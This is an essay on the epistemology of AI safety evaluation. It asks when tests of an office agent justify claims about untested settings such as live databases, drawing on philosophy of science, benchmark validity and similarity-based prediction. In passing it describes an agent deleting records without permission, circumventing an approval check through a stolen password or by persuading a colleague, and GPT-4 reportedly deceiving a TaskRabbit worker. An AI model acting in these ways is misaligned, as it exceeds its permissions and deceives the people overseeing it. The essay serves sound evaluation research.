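To apply the tracking test, evaluators must judge what would have happened in circumstances that never arose, and an agnostic may seem to have no right to make such judgements. The philosopher John Divers faced a similar problem in metaphysics. David Lewis had analysed claims about what could or would have happened in terms of possible worlds, which he took to be as real as our own. On his analysis, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when no relevant world has A without C. Divers (2004), in *Agnosticism about other worlds*, accepts this account of what the claims mean but declines to believe in any world other than the actual one.

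The agnostic can still assert many of these conditionals. Beek (2007) explains in *Can Modal Agnosticism Save Constructive Empiricism?* that the analysis requires only that no relevant world has A without C, and denying that such a world exists does not commit anyone to other worlds. The context and facts about the actual world settle which worlds are relevant. A speaker who has good reason to think that none of those has A without C may assert the conditional. The agnostic cannot assert claims such as "there could have been blue swans", which require a world with blue swans.

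(Divers also has "moderate" and "radical" agnostics, but he means something else by the labels. His moderates deny that there are worlds with contradictory descriptions, while his radicals suspend judgement even about those.)

An evaluator can take a similar position, suspending judgement on most untested conditions while asserting that a high deletion rate would have shown up in the test. Evaluators also need to be careful with the word "could". Beek distinguishes what is really possible from what is possible for all anyone knows. A moderate agnostic can write that the agent could delete live records if this means only that nobody has ruled it out. If it means that the agent has a tendency to delete live records in some circumstances, the statement is a claim about an untested condition, and the evaluator should suspend judgement on it, as on (c).

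Divers's argument shows that agnostics can assert a counterfactual whenever believers in other worlds can, but it does not supply the good reason that both need for asserting it. Blomfield (2008), in *Modal Agnosticism*, argues that agnosticism will succeed only with a supporting account of how people know what is possible, and that Divers underestimates how much his agnostic has to give up. The random draw of tasks provides grounds for the claim about the deletion rate, but nothing comparable supports a conditional about live databases.

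Divers thinks such gaps matter only if they affect what people have reason to do or think. By this standard, the moderate agnostic's silence about (c) matters, because the firm wants to know whether to connect the agent to its databases and its evaluators will not tell it. The firm can shrink the gap by using the agent only in conditions similar to those tested, or by making the test more like the intended use.

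### Narrowing the gap between test and use

Developers of self-driving cars do the first of these by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to drive. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) provides a taxonomy of these conditions and a format for describing them. It applies mainly to cars at levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, which drive themselves only in some conditions. A level 5 car would have an unlimited domain. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) gives practical guidance on writing a description that follows ISO 34503.

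Regulators now expect such descriptions. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems and built it around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the earlier draft of a UN technical regulation, reports that the draft emphasises defining the domain and requires evidence of sufficient validation for the system's intended scope. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing in the proposal, followed by monitoring after deployment.

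An operational design domain records where the developer intends the car to drive. This may be wider than where anyone has tested it, so the domain is not quite the same as the moderate agnostic's tested range. ISO's standard does not cover test procedures, so the safety case has to connect the domain to the tested range. The developer also does more than withhold judgement about conditions outside the domain, since the car is not supposed to drive itself there. That requires some way of detecting when the car has left its domain, and the standard does not cover monitoring either.

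The firm could write a similar domain for the office agent, listing the allowed languages, session lengths, kinds of storage and permissions. It could easily block connections to live databases, but detecting that a user's instructions had become unlike any in the test would be much harder.

For the second approach, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to reproduce production conditions. They should access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of past sessions, and set tasks that reflect its actual purpose. If the evaluators gave the agent wider permissions on a realistic database, the test would cover much of claim (c). But Singapore AISI also tells evaluators to isolate the test so that it cannot affect live systems in unexpected ways, and for (c) the two pieces of advice conflict. The firm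 can copy the data, permissions and traffic, but to test safely it must use a database that the company doesn't depend on, so someone still has to judge whether that difference matters.

A tested range is only useful if people who cite the result keep to it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that compare the performance of people given access to an AI system with that of others. It treats a single study as informative about "a specific configuration", not about the effects of AI in general. Its template for claims names the population, task, kind of access, comparison and period, then states that generalisation beyond that scope requires additional evidence. Claims that don't fit the template usually go beyond the evidence. Although these trials measure human outcomes, the template also suits the office agent. An evaluator using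 it would report that this version deleted nothing without permission in 1,000 short English tasks, drawn at random from a published rule and run on copied folders, and that claims about other languages, storage or versions require additional evidence.

An evaluator can work in this way without being a moderate agnostic. Cartwright recommends building situations in which known laws apply. Her example is an aeroplane, which engineers build to fit models that they know work, whereas they have to search for a model that fits the bill. Lipton answers that a fundamentalist has good reason to do the same, since a complete model of everything else may take a long time to develop. Similarly, an evaluator who holds the mechanism view can favour restricted domains and realistic tests simply because nobody yet has an established account of the agent.

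Lipton also observes that building a controlled situation requires control of the outside world. A firm that confines its agent to copied folders relies on the barrier to hold in untested conditions. Reading the barrier's code may justify that reliance, but the justification then comes from knowing what produces the barrier's behaviour, not from similarity to earlier tests.

### Why spare the near claims?

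Hume's argument applies to task 1,001 as much as to live databases, so a critic can accuse moderate agnostics of being sceptical only when it suits them. Philosophers have made the same charge against Bas van Fraassen, who holds that accepting a scientific theory means believing its claims about observable things but not its claims about unobservable ones, such as positrons. Beek reports that James Ladyman presents the difficulty as four claims, each weaker than the last: that the theory is true, that it is right about everything observable, that it is right about everything observable before the year 2001, and that it is right about the events people actually observe. The evidence available today does not favour any of these claims over the others, so van Fraassen seems to have no better reason to stop at the second than at the last.

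Van Fraassen replied that "one might as well hang for a sheep as for a lamb" is not a principle of epistemology. He argued that people who take one risk in forming a belief need not take a larger one, and that belief in positrons adds risk without any empirical gain. The first point helps the moderate agnostic, but the second does not, because claim (c) concerns events that anyone could observe and the firm would gain a great deal from knowing whether it is true. Van Fraassen also draws his line in a different place, because someone who accepts a theory in his sense believes its claims about all observable events, including those unlike anything in the evidence.

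A better reply is to point to the narrower assumptions behind each claim, rather than use Hume's argument as a reason for silence. Evaluators can check the assumptions behind (a), but they have no evidence for the assumptions about permissions and storage that (c) also needs. This doesn't solve Hume's problem, but evaluators can distinguish the two claims without solving it.

The reply does leave the view open to an objection from the opposite side. If (c) lacks only evidence about permissions and storage, knowledge of how the agent works might supply that evidence without a test on a similar case. Moderate agnostics already rely on such knowledge when they count tomorrow's run as similar to today's. They need to explain why they may use it to dismiss a small difference but not to draw conclusions about a case that differs greatly.

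Moderate agnostics can answer that claims about similar cases depend less on background knowledge. For a similar case, evaluators need it only to show that a few differences don't matter, because the 1,000 observations support the rest of the claim. For a distant case, they have to predict the behaviour largely from background knowledge, and may not notice an error in it until the system fails. This is a good reason to demand stronger support for claims about conditions further from those tested, but it does not establish a boundary beyond which every claim must be rejected. Cartwright does not propose such a boundary. She distrusts predictions about how far theories will extend when those predictions rest on anecdotes from the history of science, and recommends assessing the evidence for each specific hypothesis in detail. Moderate agnosticism is therefore easier to defend as a default than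 as a prohibition. Under the default, evaluators suspend judgement on a distant claim until someone gives a good argument for it.

### The assumptions behind the caution

Political scientists have argued over whether an agnostic method can avoid assumptions. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues, 2024) responds to Kevin Munger, who argued that a researcher unwilling to make strong assumptions cannot generalise to the future. The argument is that applying a result in a new setting requires knowledge of that setting, and nobody has knowledge of the future. If this is right, it threatens (a) as well as (d), because every further task comes after the test. A moderate agnostic who counted the date as part of the tested range could make no claims about behaviour after the last run.

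Jang and colleagues answer that even an ideal experiment depends on assumptions. Munger described randomised trials as requiring no modelling assumptions about the world, though he later told them he was reporting the usual argument, not his own opinion. To define the effect of a treatment, researchers normally assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and that the treatment has no hidden variations. Jang and colleagues therefore prefer to call the agnostic approach "assumption-skeptical" instead of assumption-free. Some assumptions are so modest that people forget they are making them. For example, people expect a light switch to work as it did last time because they understand its mechanism to be stable in normal use.

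Interpreting the office agent's test requires the same two assumptions, even before anyone projects from it. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, a warning in run 12 could make it more careful in the remaining 988, and the evaluators would not have 1,000 separate observations. If the provider moved some runs to a different model at busy times, the results would not describe a single agent. The critics are therefore right that moderate agnosticism requires assumptions, but anyone who learns anything from the test has to make them too. The moderate agnostic can reasonably respond by listing them in the report.

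The similarity criterion is easier to abuse. Reynolds warns that using the same term for different tasks can hide the differences between them, as when people assume that a benchmark score on "legal tasks" carries over to the "legal tasks" a law firm performs. An evaluator who treated all "file management" as similar could accept (c) while claiming not to go beyond the evidence. Reynolds lists four common sources of support for a projection: sampling the target cases directly, deliberately varying the features suspected of making a difference, background knowledge about which differences matter, and repeating the study with new kinds of task, systems, sites or periods. He says that merely asserting similarity cannot replace any of them. For claim (b), the evaluators could run some short sessions in Portuguese and some long ones in English to see whether either change affects deletions. They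 would still need to run long sessions in Portuguese to find out whether the combination does.

Munger also holds that social knowledge decays at an unpredictable rate. Jang and colleagues reply that many of the changes are adaptations by people with incentives, which researchers can study. They give the example of AI companies, which have a strong incentive to adapt their models to well-known benchmarks. This matters for claim (d) because the office agent's developer can adapt to the test, even though a stored copy of the agent does not. If the developer trains the next version on tasks like the evaluators', that version may pass another 1,000 of them without being any safer elsewhere.

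## The mechanism view: claims about dissimilar cases

Holders of the mechanism view think that an established account of what produces the agent's behaviour can justify overriding the moderate agnostic's default and accepting claim (c), even without a test on anything like a live database.

Physics offers many precedents, including gravitational redshift, which the philosopher Hoefer mentions in *For Fundamentalism*. General relativity implies that light moving away from a massive body shifts towards the red end of the spectrum, and the Pound-Rebka experiment confirmed this. The prediction came from equations that cover both light and falling stones, and a list of resemblances between the two would not have yielded it.

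### Hydrogen in the laboratory and in the living room

Hoefer defends the belief in universal laws against Cartwright, who trusts a law only where its models fit. His main example is the hydrogen atom. Schrödinger's equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, has an exact solution for one proton and one electron. The solution explains why the atom is stable and gives its possible energies, and the differences between these match the energies of the light that hydrogen emits. Physicists don't have to adjust the model by hand to get these results. They have to approximate for larger atoms, but Hoefer attributes this to human limitations and thinks the same law applies to those atoms too.

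He argues that the law extends beyond the laboratory because matter everywhere consists of the same few kinds of particle. A hydrogen atom in a measuring instrument is much the same as one floating in a living room, so the simplest hypothesis is that one law governs both. He adds that a rule against going beyond the modelled cases is close to the view that laws hold only where someone has shown that they hold, which amounts to refusing to make any inductions. Under such a rule, a physicist who believes that Schrödinger's equation holds inside a car engine would have to derive the explosions in its cylinders from the equation, which nobody can do.

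In her published reply, Cartwright accepts more than Hoefer suggests. She agrees that a theory holds, in or out of the laboratory, wherever its concepts correctly describe all the relevant features of the situation. But hydrogen atoms in different places are subject to different influences, and she doubts that quantum mechanics can represent all of those influences. She thinks Hoefer assumes that because physicists can represent some of the relevant features, they can represent them all.

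Hoefer's argument seems to fit a stored language model even better than it fits hydrogen. The office agent's parameters, the numbers set during training, are the same whether it works in copied folders or on live databases, and the same arithmetic turns inputs into outputs in both places. People with access to the model know this "law" exactly, but it hardly helps them with (c), just as Schrödinger's equation hardly helps a car mechanic. In general, nobody can derive a statement about deletions from the arithmetic without running the agent on particular inputs. Evaluators need a regularity about permissions and files, and that regularity might fail on live databases even though the arithmetic stays the same.

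### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists often extrapolate without exact equations. Suppose a toxicologist finds that a chemical causes liver tumours in rats and wants to know whether it also causes them in humans. The result will hold in humans if the chemical acts through the same process in both species. But to establish that, the toxicologist apparently has to find out how the chemical acts in humans, and anyone who knew that would not need the rat study. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

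Steel answers that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. Researchers work out the process in rats step by step, then compare the two species only at the steps where they are likely to differ. Late steps are especially informative. If every route to a tumour passes through one late step, earlier differences matter only if they change what happens at that step, so a match there makes many other comparisons unnecessary.

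The office agent has such a late step if it can delete records only through a separate program that requires a signed approval. To accept (c) on this basis, evaluators need to know that the program also controls deletion in the live databases, that it works as intended, and that no other route to deletion exists. They can check this by reading code, configuration files and lists of permissions, without giving the agent access to live records. Their argument is not circular, because they don't have to know what the agent would try to do with those records.

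If the only safeguard is the caution the agent learned in training, the decisive step happens inside the model, and evaluators have no short program to read. They can instead try to attribute a lasting trait to the agent, predict its success by comparing its abilities with the demands of a task, or examine its internal workings.

### Attributing a trait

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, contrasts two styles of evaluation using a maze-solving system. Performance-oriented evaluation reports the percentage of test mazes the system solved, while capability-oriented evaluation reports a property of the system, such as the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve. Adding easy mazes to the test raises the percentage but should leave the size limit unchanged, so the limit is a better guide to performance on a new set of mazes. However, evaluators can't observe a capability directly,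 and a test that measures it well in one population may fail in another. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on an intelligence test designed for humans, at least partly because it can't read.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) borrows a framework from psychological testing to say what such an inference requires. To draw an inference I from a benchmark measurement M, researchers need assumptions A, called *validity conditions*, such that M and A together imply I. In this framework, researchers state the inference, list its conditions, collect evidence for and against each one, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

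More ambitious inferences require more conditions to hold. Generalising to new cases from the same source, as in claim (a), requires a large random sample that had no influence on the model. Extrapolating to other benchmarks also requires that performance stay stable when the problem or the data change, and that scores on one metric be informative about scores on others. A conclusion about a broad task such as "image classification" also requires that the benchmark's problem, data and metric capture what people mean by the task.

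Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to ImageNet, a benchmark in which models assign photographs to 1,000 classes. Reported error rates fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015, and researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. When another team rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Studies with other image collections found a similar pattern. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often they will be wrong on other images. A ranking of agents is likewise not enough for a firm that needs to know how often its agent will delete something.

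The other case concerns a claim that something *cannot* be predicted. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, participants made 160 submissions predicting outcomes for 15-year-olds from a long-running survey of American families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Researchers wondered whether such outcomes are inherently unpredictable. That conclusion would require enough data and the right variables, but the survey had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families. Later interviews also revealed causes that the survey had not measured, such as one girl's strong social network outside her immediate family. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that predictions from the data typically available will probably be poor. Someone who claims that no account of a language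 model could ever predict its behaviour in new settings would also need enough data and the right variables to support that claim.

Claims about a hidden trait also need a theory. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed placing such a trait in a *nomological network*, a set of lawlike links between the trait, other traits and things people can observe. Freiesleben and Zezulka think that testing language models for capabilities requires such a theory and test data that represent the observable behaviour the theory links to the capability.

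Suppose the evaluators explain the 1,000 clean runs by saying that the agent respects permissions. A network for this trait would imply that the agent also asks before sending an email in someone's name and goes ahead once it has approval. It would also have to distinguish respect for permissions from timidity, because an agent that hardly ever deletes anything would pass the original test too. Evaluators could check these predictions in a copy of the office's systems. If the predictions held, evidence from several kinds of task would support the trait, but (c) would still need evidence that the trait doesn't depend on the kind of storage or the extent of the agent's permissions.

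Freiesleben and Zezulka warn that psychologists have struggled for decades to establish such theories for humans, and that it is unclear whether theories of human cognition apply to language models at all. The more a claim about live databases depends on the word "respects", the more it depends on a theory that nobody has tested.

### Matching abilities to demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, directly tested whether capabilities predict performance. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or attention to detail in a long text. Each rubric runs from 0 to "5+". The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters on a sample.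 The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on each rubric's scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so abilities and demands are in the same units.

One of the models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands levels 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and the model got 90.5 per cent of GSM8K right. It got 13.3 per cent on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. Both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning, and a single score for "reasoning" would not have shown the difference.

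Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a model would answer individual questions correctly. Its inputs were the 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They measured how often the forest gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 on this measure and perfect prediction gives 1.

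| Questions to predict | Correct ordering | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks withheld from training | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Whole benchmarks withheld from training | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

These figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but its score fell much further on withheld benchmarks. The demand scales therefore help most on the least familiar cases, as someone who holds the mechanism view would expect. Even so, the forest puts about one pair in four in the wrong order on a new benchmark.

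An earlier version, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), reports that the decline was generally larger for models trained to reason at length. On withheld benchmarks, the score fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the 20 benchmarks, which leave many combinations of demands uncovered and contain too few questions hard enough for the best models to get wrong. They expect the decline to disappear if the training questions cover the possible combinations well.

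Other work with ability profiles shows a similar dependence on coverage. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates the abilities of 41 models on one benchmark and predicts their answers on another. Its predictions score between 0.77 and 0.86 on average, but the benchmarks are all sets of mathematics questions. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits a coding agent's ability into one part for the language model and one for the scaffold, the software around the model. Its predictions for untested pairings of model and scaffold were very strong, but its difficulty predictions for a completely new benchmark were only a "coarse first estimate".

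The split matters for claim (d), because a firm may put a new model into an old scaffold. If nobody has tested the new model in any scaffold, its contribution to the ability is unknown. The method in *SkillEval* (2026), which is meant for new models, starts from the average profile of 3,048 earlier models and adjusts it using a limited number of the new model's answers. This may reduce the testing needed, but evaluators still have to test the new version before they can say much about it.

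Claims (c) and (d) face a further difficulty because Zhou and colleagues predict whether a model *can* answer a question, while the firm wants to know whether the agent *will* delete a file that it could leave alone. The firm's question is about propensities, or what a system tends to do when it could do otherwise. Zhou and colleagues invite others to write rubrics for propensities, and *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of their co-authors, describes this as a particularly exciting extension for AI safety. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses how to measure propensities. But even a good scale for caution would need to be much more precise than present scales. A predictor with an average error of 4 percentage points can't reliably distinguish an agent that deletes records in one task in 1,000 from one that does so in one task in 50.

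### What behaviour shows about cognition

Some critics think that evaluators should not infer capabilities from behaviour, because people tend to see minds where there are none. In the 1960s, users of the simple chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) describes a more recent case. In 2023, evaluators reported that GPT-4 had deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, into solving a test meant to keep bots out. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that GPT-4 had needed heavy prompting throughout, and that it was unclear whether it had the kind of beliefs that lying requires. Good performance can also mislead evaluators. Go programs that play better than any human have lost to strategies that exploit their failure to grasp a basic feature of the game.

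Rushing finds a common rule in the work of several critics, including the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The rule, which he calls the *overattribution heuristic*, is that behaviour is no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think that the system has or lacks it. For Bender and Koller, the relevant feature is a connection between words and the things they refer to. For Marcus, it is a type of internal representation that can support general rules.

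Rushing argues that the rule leads to an absurd result. Suppose that having the theoretical feature makes a system more likely to have the ability, and that passing a test also makes the ability more likely, whether or not the system has the feature. Under the rule, if nobody knows whether the system has the feature, passing must leave the probability of the ability unchanged. This is possible only if passing makes the system less likely to have the feature.

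In an invented example, systems that pass have the ability with probability 0.9 if they have the feature and 0.3 if they don't. For systems that fail, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. The overall probability is 0.4 in both groups only if one in six of the systems that pass have the feature, compared with one in two of those that fail. A critic who follows the rule would therefore have to treat a chatbot's failure to answer questions as a sign that its words are connected to the world.

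The argument works against the strict rule. Rushing also rejects a weaker version, on which behaviour is very slight evidence unless theory supports it, because he says it usually leads to the same absurdity or requires the behaviour to be extremely common. But his theorem allows an exception when passing makes hardly any difference in one of the two groups, and the critics' position seems to be that exception. They think that a system without the feature practically never has the ability, whatever it does in a test. Suppose the chance that a system has the feature is 2 per cent if it passes and 1 per cent if it fails, and the probability of the ability is 0.9 in systems that have the feature and pass, 0.5 in those that have it and fail, and zero in all others. Passing then raises the overall probability of the ability from 0.5 per cent to 1.8 per cent. That is slight evidence in absolute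 terms, and passing still counts in favour of the feature.

So a critic can consistently give behaviour little weight if they are very confident that the feature is both rare and necessary. Rushing proposes that evaluators make such confidence explicit by considering several causal models of how the behaviour might arise, weighing the evidence by how plausible each model is, and revising those weights when a system does something that a favoured model did not predict. Repeated success at tasks that supposedly require the feature should therefore make critics doubt that it is necessary.

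The office agent's 1,000 clean runs are therefore some evidence that it respects permissions, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced them. Timidity or a habit of checking for "final" in file names could also explain the runs. Rushing's proposal gives evaluators a reason to take the trait seriously, but they can't accept (c) while these rival explanations remain plausible and imply different behaviour on live databases.

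### Looking inside the model

Rushing quotes the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who holds that behaviour will support much stronger conclusions once researchers understand the mechanisms that produce it. Pavlick is asking whether language models process language as humans do, and she thinks nobody can assert that they do or that they don't until researchers better understand the models' internal workings. She grants that this sets a higher standard for models than for people, but researchers can in principle inspect a model far more closely than a living brain.

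Inspecting an agent's internals could help where the rival explanations predict the same result in every test. An agent that follows the user's instructions about deletion uses different information from one that looks for "final" in file names. Researchers could look for an internal signal that is present when the agent lacks permission, suppress it, and see whether the agent stops asking for permission. If it does, they have evidence of what makes the agent cautious in copied folders.

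The extrapolator's circle arises again here, because the signal might not respond to permissions on a live database. Researchers can partly check this by giving the agent recorded database requests while it is disconnected from everything. They would then have to predict from the signal which requests end in a deletion, run the agent on a realistic copy of the database, and count the false alarms and misses. For (c), a miss is more serious than a false alarm. Even a signal that performed well might not be the only cause of caution or carelessness, since a model may reach the same decision in more than one way.

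Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee better predictions. Some methods predict errors from the model's own uncertainty, which often requires at least partial access to its internals. Zhou and colleagues report that these methods do no better than predictors that work from outside the model. The comparison covers only predictions of whether answers will be correct, so it doesn't show that a causal account of deletions would fail. It does mean evaluators should judge an internal finding by its predictions, as they would any other evidence.

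The choice of test matters too. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that agreement between a hidden profile and tasks designed around the same idea "could be self-fulfilling". It therefore also compares the profiles with two established tasks, one on common misconceptions and one on completing sequences of brackets, and with ratings from a separate language model that isn't told which system it is judging. An internal signal for permissions would need a similar check, using tasks written by people who had no part in finding the signal.

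### Is a shared mechanism just another similarity?

A moderate agnostic can reply that two cases with the same mechanism are similar. Copied folders and live databases may differ in almost every visible way, but if the same approval program controls deletion in both, they are alike in the respect that matters. This reply fits the expectation that better coverage of demands will improve predictions on new benchmarks, since that expectation relies on new questions being similar to old ones when their demands are similar. On this reading, the mechanism view is a form of moderate agnosticism with a better criterion for similarity.

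The reply is largely correct, but a moderate who accepts it can no longer reject (c) simply because the storage and permissions differ from those in the test. Whether two cases count as similar now depends on what people have discovered about causes, and a discovery can link cases that nobody would have called similar before, as general relativity did with light and falling stones. Moderates and holders of the mechanism view then disagree mainly about evidence. A moderate will want observations from conditions close to the target before agreeing that the mechanism is shared, while a holder of the mechanism view will sometimes infer this from how the system is built.

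Cartwright's condition that a theory must describe all the relevant features is useful to both sides. With the approval program, evaluators have to ask how else a record might disappear. The agent might find another user's password, run a backup tool that overwrites old entries, or persuade a colleague to delete them. Engineers can close the first two routes and check that they are closed, and the firm can narrow (c) to deletions that the agent carries out itself. If the only protection is learned caution, evaluators have no comparable list to check, so they should still suspend judgement on (c).

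## What makes an untested case similar enough

Anyone who accepts claim (a) but not every claim about the office agent has to judge that some untested cases are similar enough to the tested ones. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Nelson Goodman calls similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" and argues that saying two things are similar means little until someone specifies in what respects.

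### Similar in what respect?

Counting shared properties does not give a useful definition of similarity. If one shared property is enough, any two things are similar, and if all properties must be shared, no two things are. Comparing the number of shared properties doesn't help either if, like Goodman, we treat a property as the set of things that have it, because any two things then share the same number. In a universe of three things, any two belong together to exactly two sets, the pair and the set of all three. In a universe of n things, any two share exactly 2^(n−2) properties, so a task in one copied folder has as many properties in common with an umbrella as with a task in another copied folder.

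How similar two things are depends on which properties matter, and that depends on who is comparing them and why. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a spectator may notice colour and shape, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about destination and ownership. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water with a drop of red vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third because both are water.

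Once someone names the relevant property, the word "similar" adds nothing. Saying that two tasks are similar in being short and in English just means that both are short and in English. Evaluators can therefore replace "similar tasks" in their reports with a list of the relevant properties they share.

They still need a reason for choosing one list over another, and Goodman denies that similarity can provide it. He says the future will be like the past, but he doesn't know in what way, because wherever the next point on a graph falls, some curve will pass through it and all the earlier ones. He suspects that people get their standards of similarity from the predictions they are used to making, not the other way round. Even whether two runs count as the same experiment depends on a theory about which differences matter.

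Quine (1969) gives the intuitive reply to the puzzle about "grue", that two green emeralds are more similar than two grue ones would be if only one of them were green. But he admits that a general notion of similarity has doubtful scientific standing. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) argues that psychological research has made the notion respectable enough to keep. It draws on Amos Tversky's account, which compares sets of features, and on Peter Gärdenfors's, which represents similarity as nearness in a geometric space. Both accounts still need someone to choose the features or dimensions.

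People's judgements of similarity also don't always behave like distances. If A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be very far from C, but psychologists have found that similarity judgements can break this rule when A resembles B in one respect and B resembles C in another. For example, a short English session resembles a short Portuguese one in length, and the short Portuguese session resembles a long Portuguese one in language, but the short English session and the long Portuguese one share neither.

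### Weighting past cases

Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, turn judgements of similarity into predictions. In their example, a patient asks her doctor how likely an operation is to succeed. Earlier patients differed from her in age, weight and blood pressure, and had different surgeons. The overall success rate ignores these differences, but there may be no earlier patient exactly like her. The proposal is to count every patient and give more weight to those who resemble her:

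predicted rate = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred in past case i and 0 if it did not, and sᵢ is the similarity between case i and the new case. If all the similarities are equal, the result is the ordinary frequency. If the similarity is 1 for exact matches and 0 for all other cases, the result is the frequency among exact matches.

Suppose a firm wants to know whether another agent will delete records without permission in a Portuguese session with a database tool. In the firm's four trials, one English session with the tool ended in an unauthorised deletion, and three Portuguese sessions without it went well. The new case differs from the failure only in language and from the successes only in tool access. Suppose also that a minor difference gives a similarity of 0.9 and a major one gives 0.1.

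| Evaluator's judgement | Similarity to the failure | Similarity to each success | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language is minor, tool access is major | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% |
| Language is major, tool access is minor | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 / (0.1 + 2.7) = about 4% |

Two evaluators could agree on everything that happened in the four trials and still make these two predictions. An evaluator who writes that "most similar trials went well" has in effect chosen the lower row, perhaps without noticing.

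The formula only averages past outcomes, so it can't follow a trend beyond them. Gilboa and his co-authors imagine a variable with values from 1 to 4 and success rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. Most people would expect about 50 per cent at a value of 5, but the formula can't predict more than 40. If the values were hours of the office agent's work and the percentages were deletion rates, the formula would underestimate the danger of a five-hour session.

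With 1,000 clean runs, every yᵢ is 0, so the formula predicts a deletion rate of zero everywhere, including on live databases, whatever the similarities. A moderate agnostic therefore can't use the predicted rate to decide where to stop making claims. The sum of the similarities is more useful, because it measures how much relevant evidence there is. A thousand runs with a similarity of 0.9 count as much as 900 exact matches, while a thousand with a similarity of 0.001 count as much as one. But a million of those distant runs would count as much as 1,000 exact matches, even if they all lacked the one feature that causes deletions. So the criterion should also set a minimum similarity for each case that counts.

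Gilboa and colleagues also warn against using the formula when past cases influence the new one. Their example is war, where governments learn from the last conflict and so change the likelihood of the next. Developers likewise try to remove the failures they find. If the current version deletes files, the next version could therefore be less likely to do so, but the formula would give a higher estimate of that likelihood. This makes the method less suitable for claim (d) than for claims about a fixed version.

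### Learning the weights from records

Gilboa and his co-authors want to avoid depending on an expert's opinion about which differences matter, so they estimate the weights from the records. They hide the outcome of one past case, predict it from the others using a candidate set of weights, and note the squared error. After doing this for every case, they keep the weights with the smallest total error. A common form of the similarity function is

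s = exp(−[w₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + wₘ(xₘ − xₘ′)²])

where x and x′ are the features of the two cases and each w is the weight on one feature. A weight of zero means that the feature makes no difference. If each feature is coded 0 or 1, the similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the example correspond to weights of about 0.1 and 2.3. With this function, the effects of several differences multiply, so a case with two minor differences has a similarity of 0.81. The function can't represent two changes that are harmless separately but matter a great deal together, as a new language and a longer session might in claim (b).

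Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, ask whether people with the same records will learn to give the same weight to each feature when judging similarity. They call learning these weights second-order induction because people use past cases to learn how to learn from past cases. For example, children may judge a car by its colour, while adults have learned from experience that the make is a better guide to its quality.

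One of the paper's results is encouraging, but it assumes that a fixed number of features determine the outcome through a continuous function and that the cases are drawn independently from the whole range of possible values. With enough such cases, the best-fitting weights will very probably pick out exactly the features that matter, and people who choose slightly different weights will make nearly the same predictions. The other result covers records with many features and relatively few cases, where the features need not determine the outcome. Very probably, different sets of features will then fit the records about equally well, but no near-best choice of weights will use all of those sets together. The paper contrasts predicting when water boils, where anyone can run more experiments and only a few conditions matter, with predicting whether a revolution will succeed.

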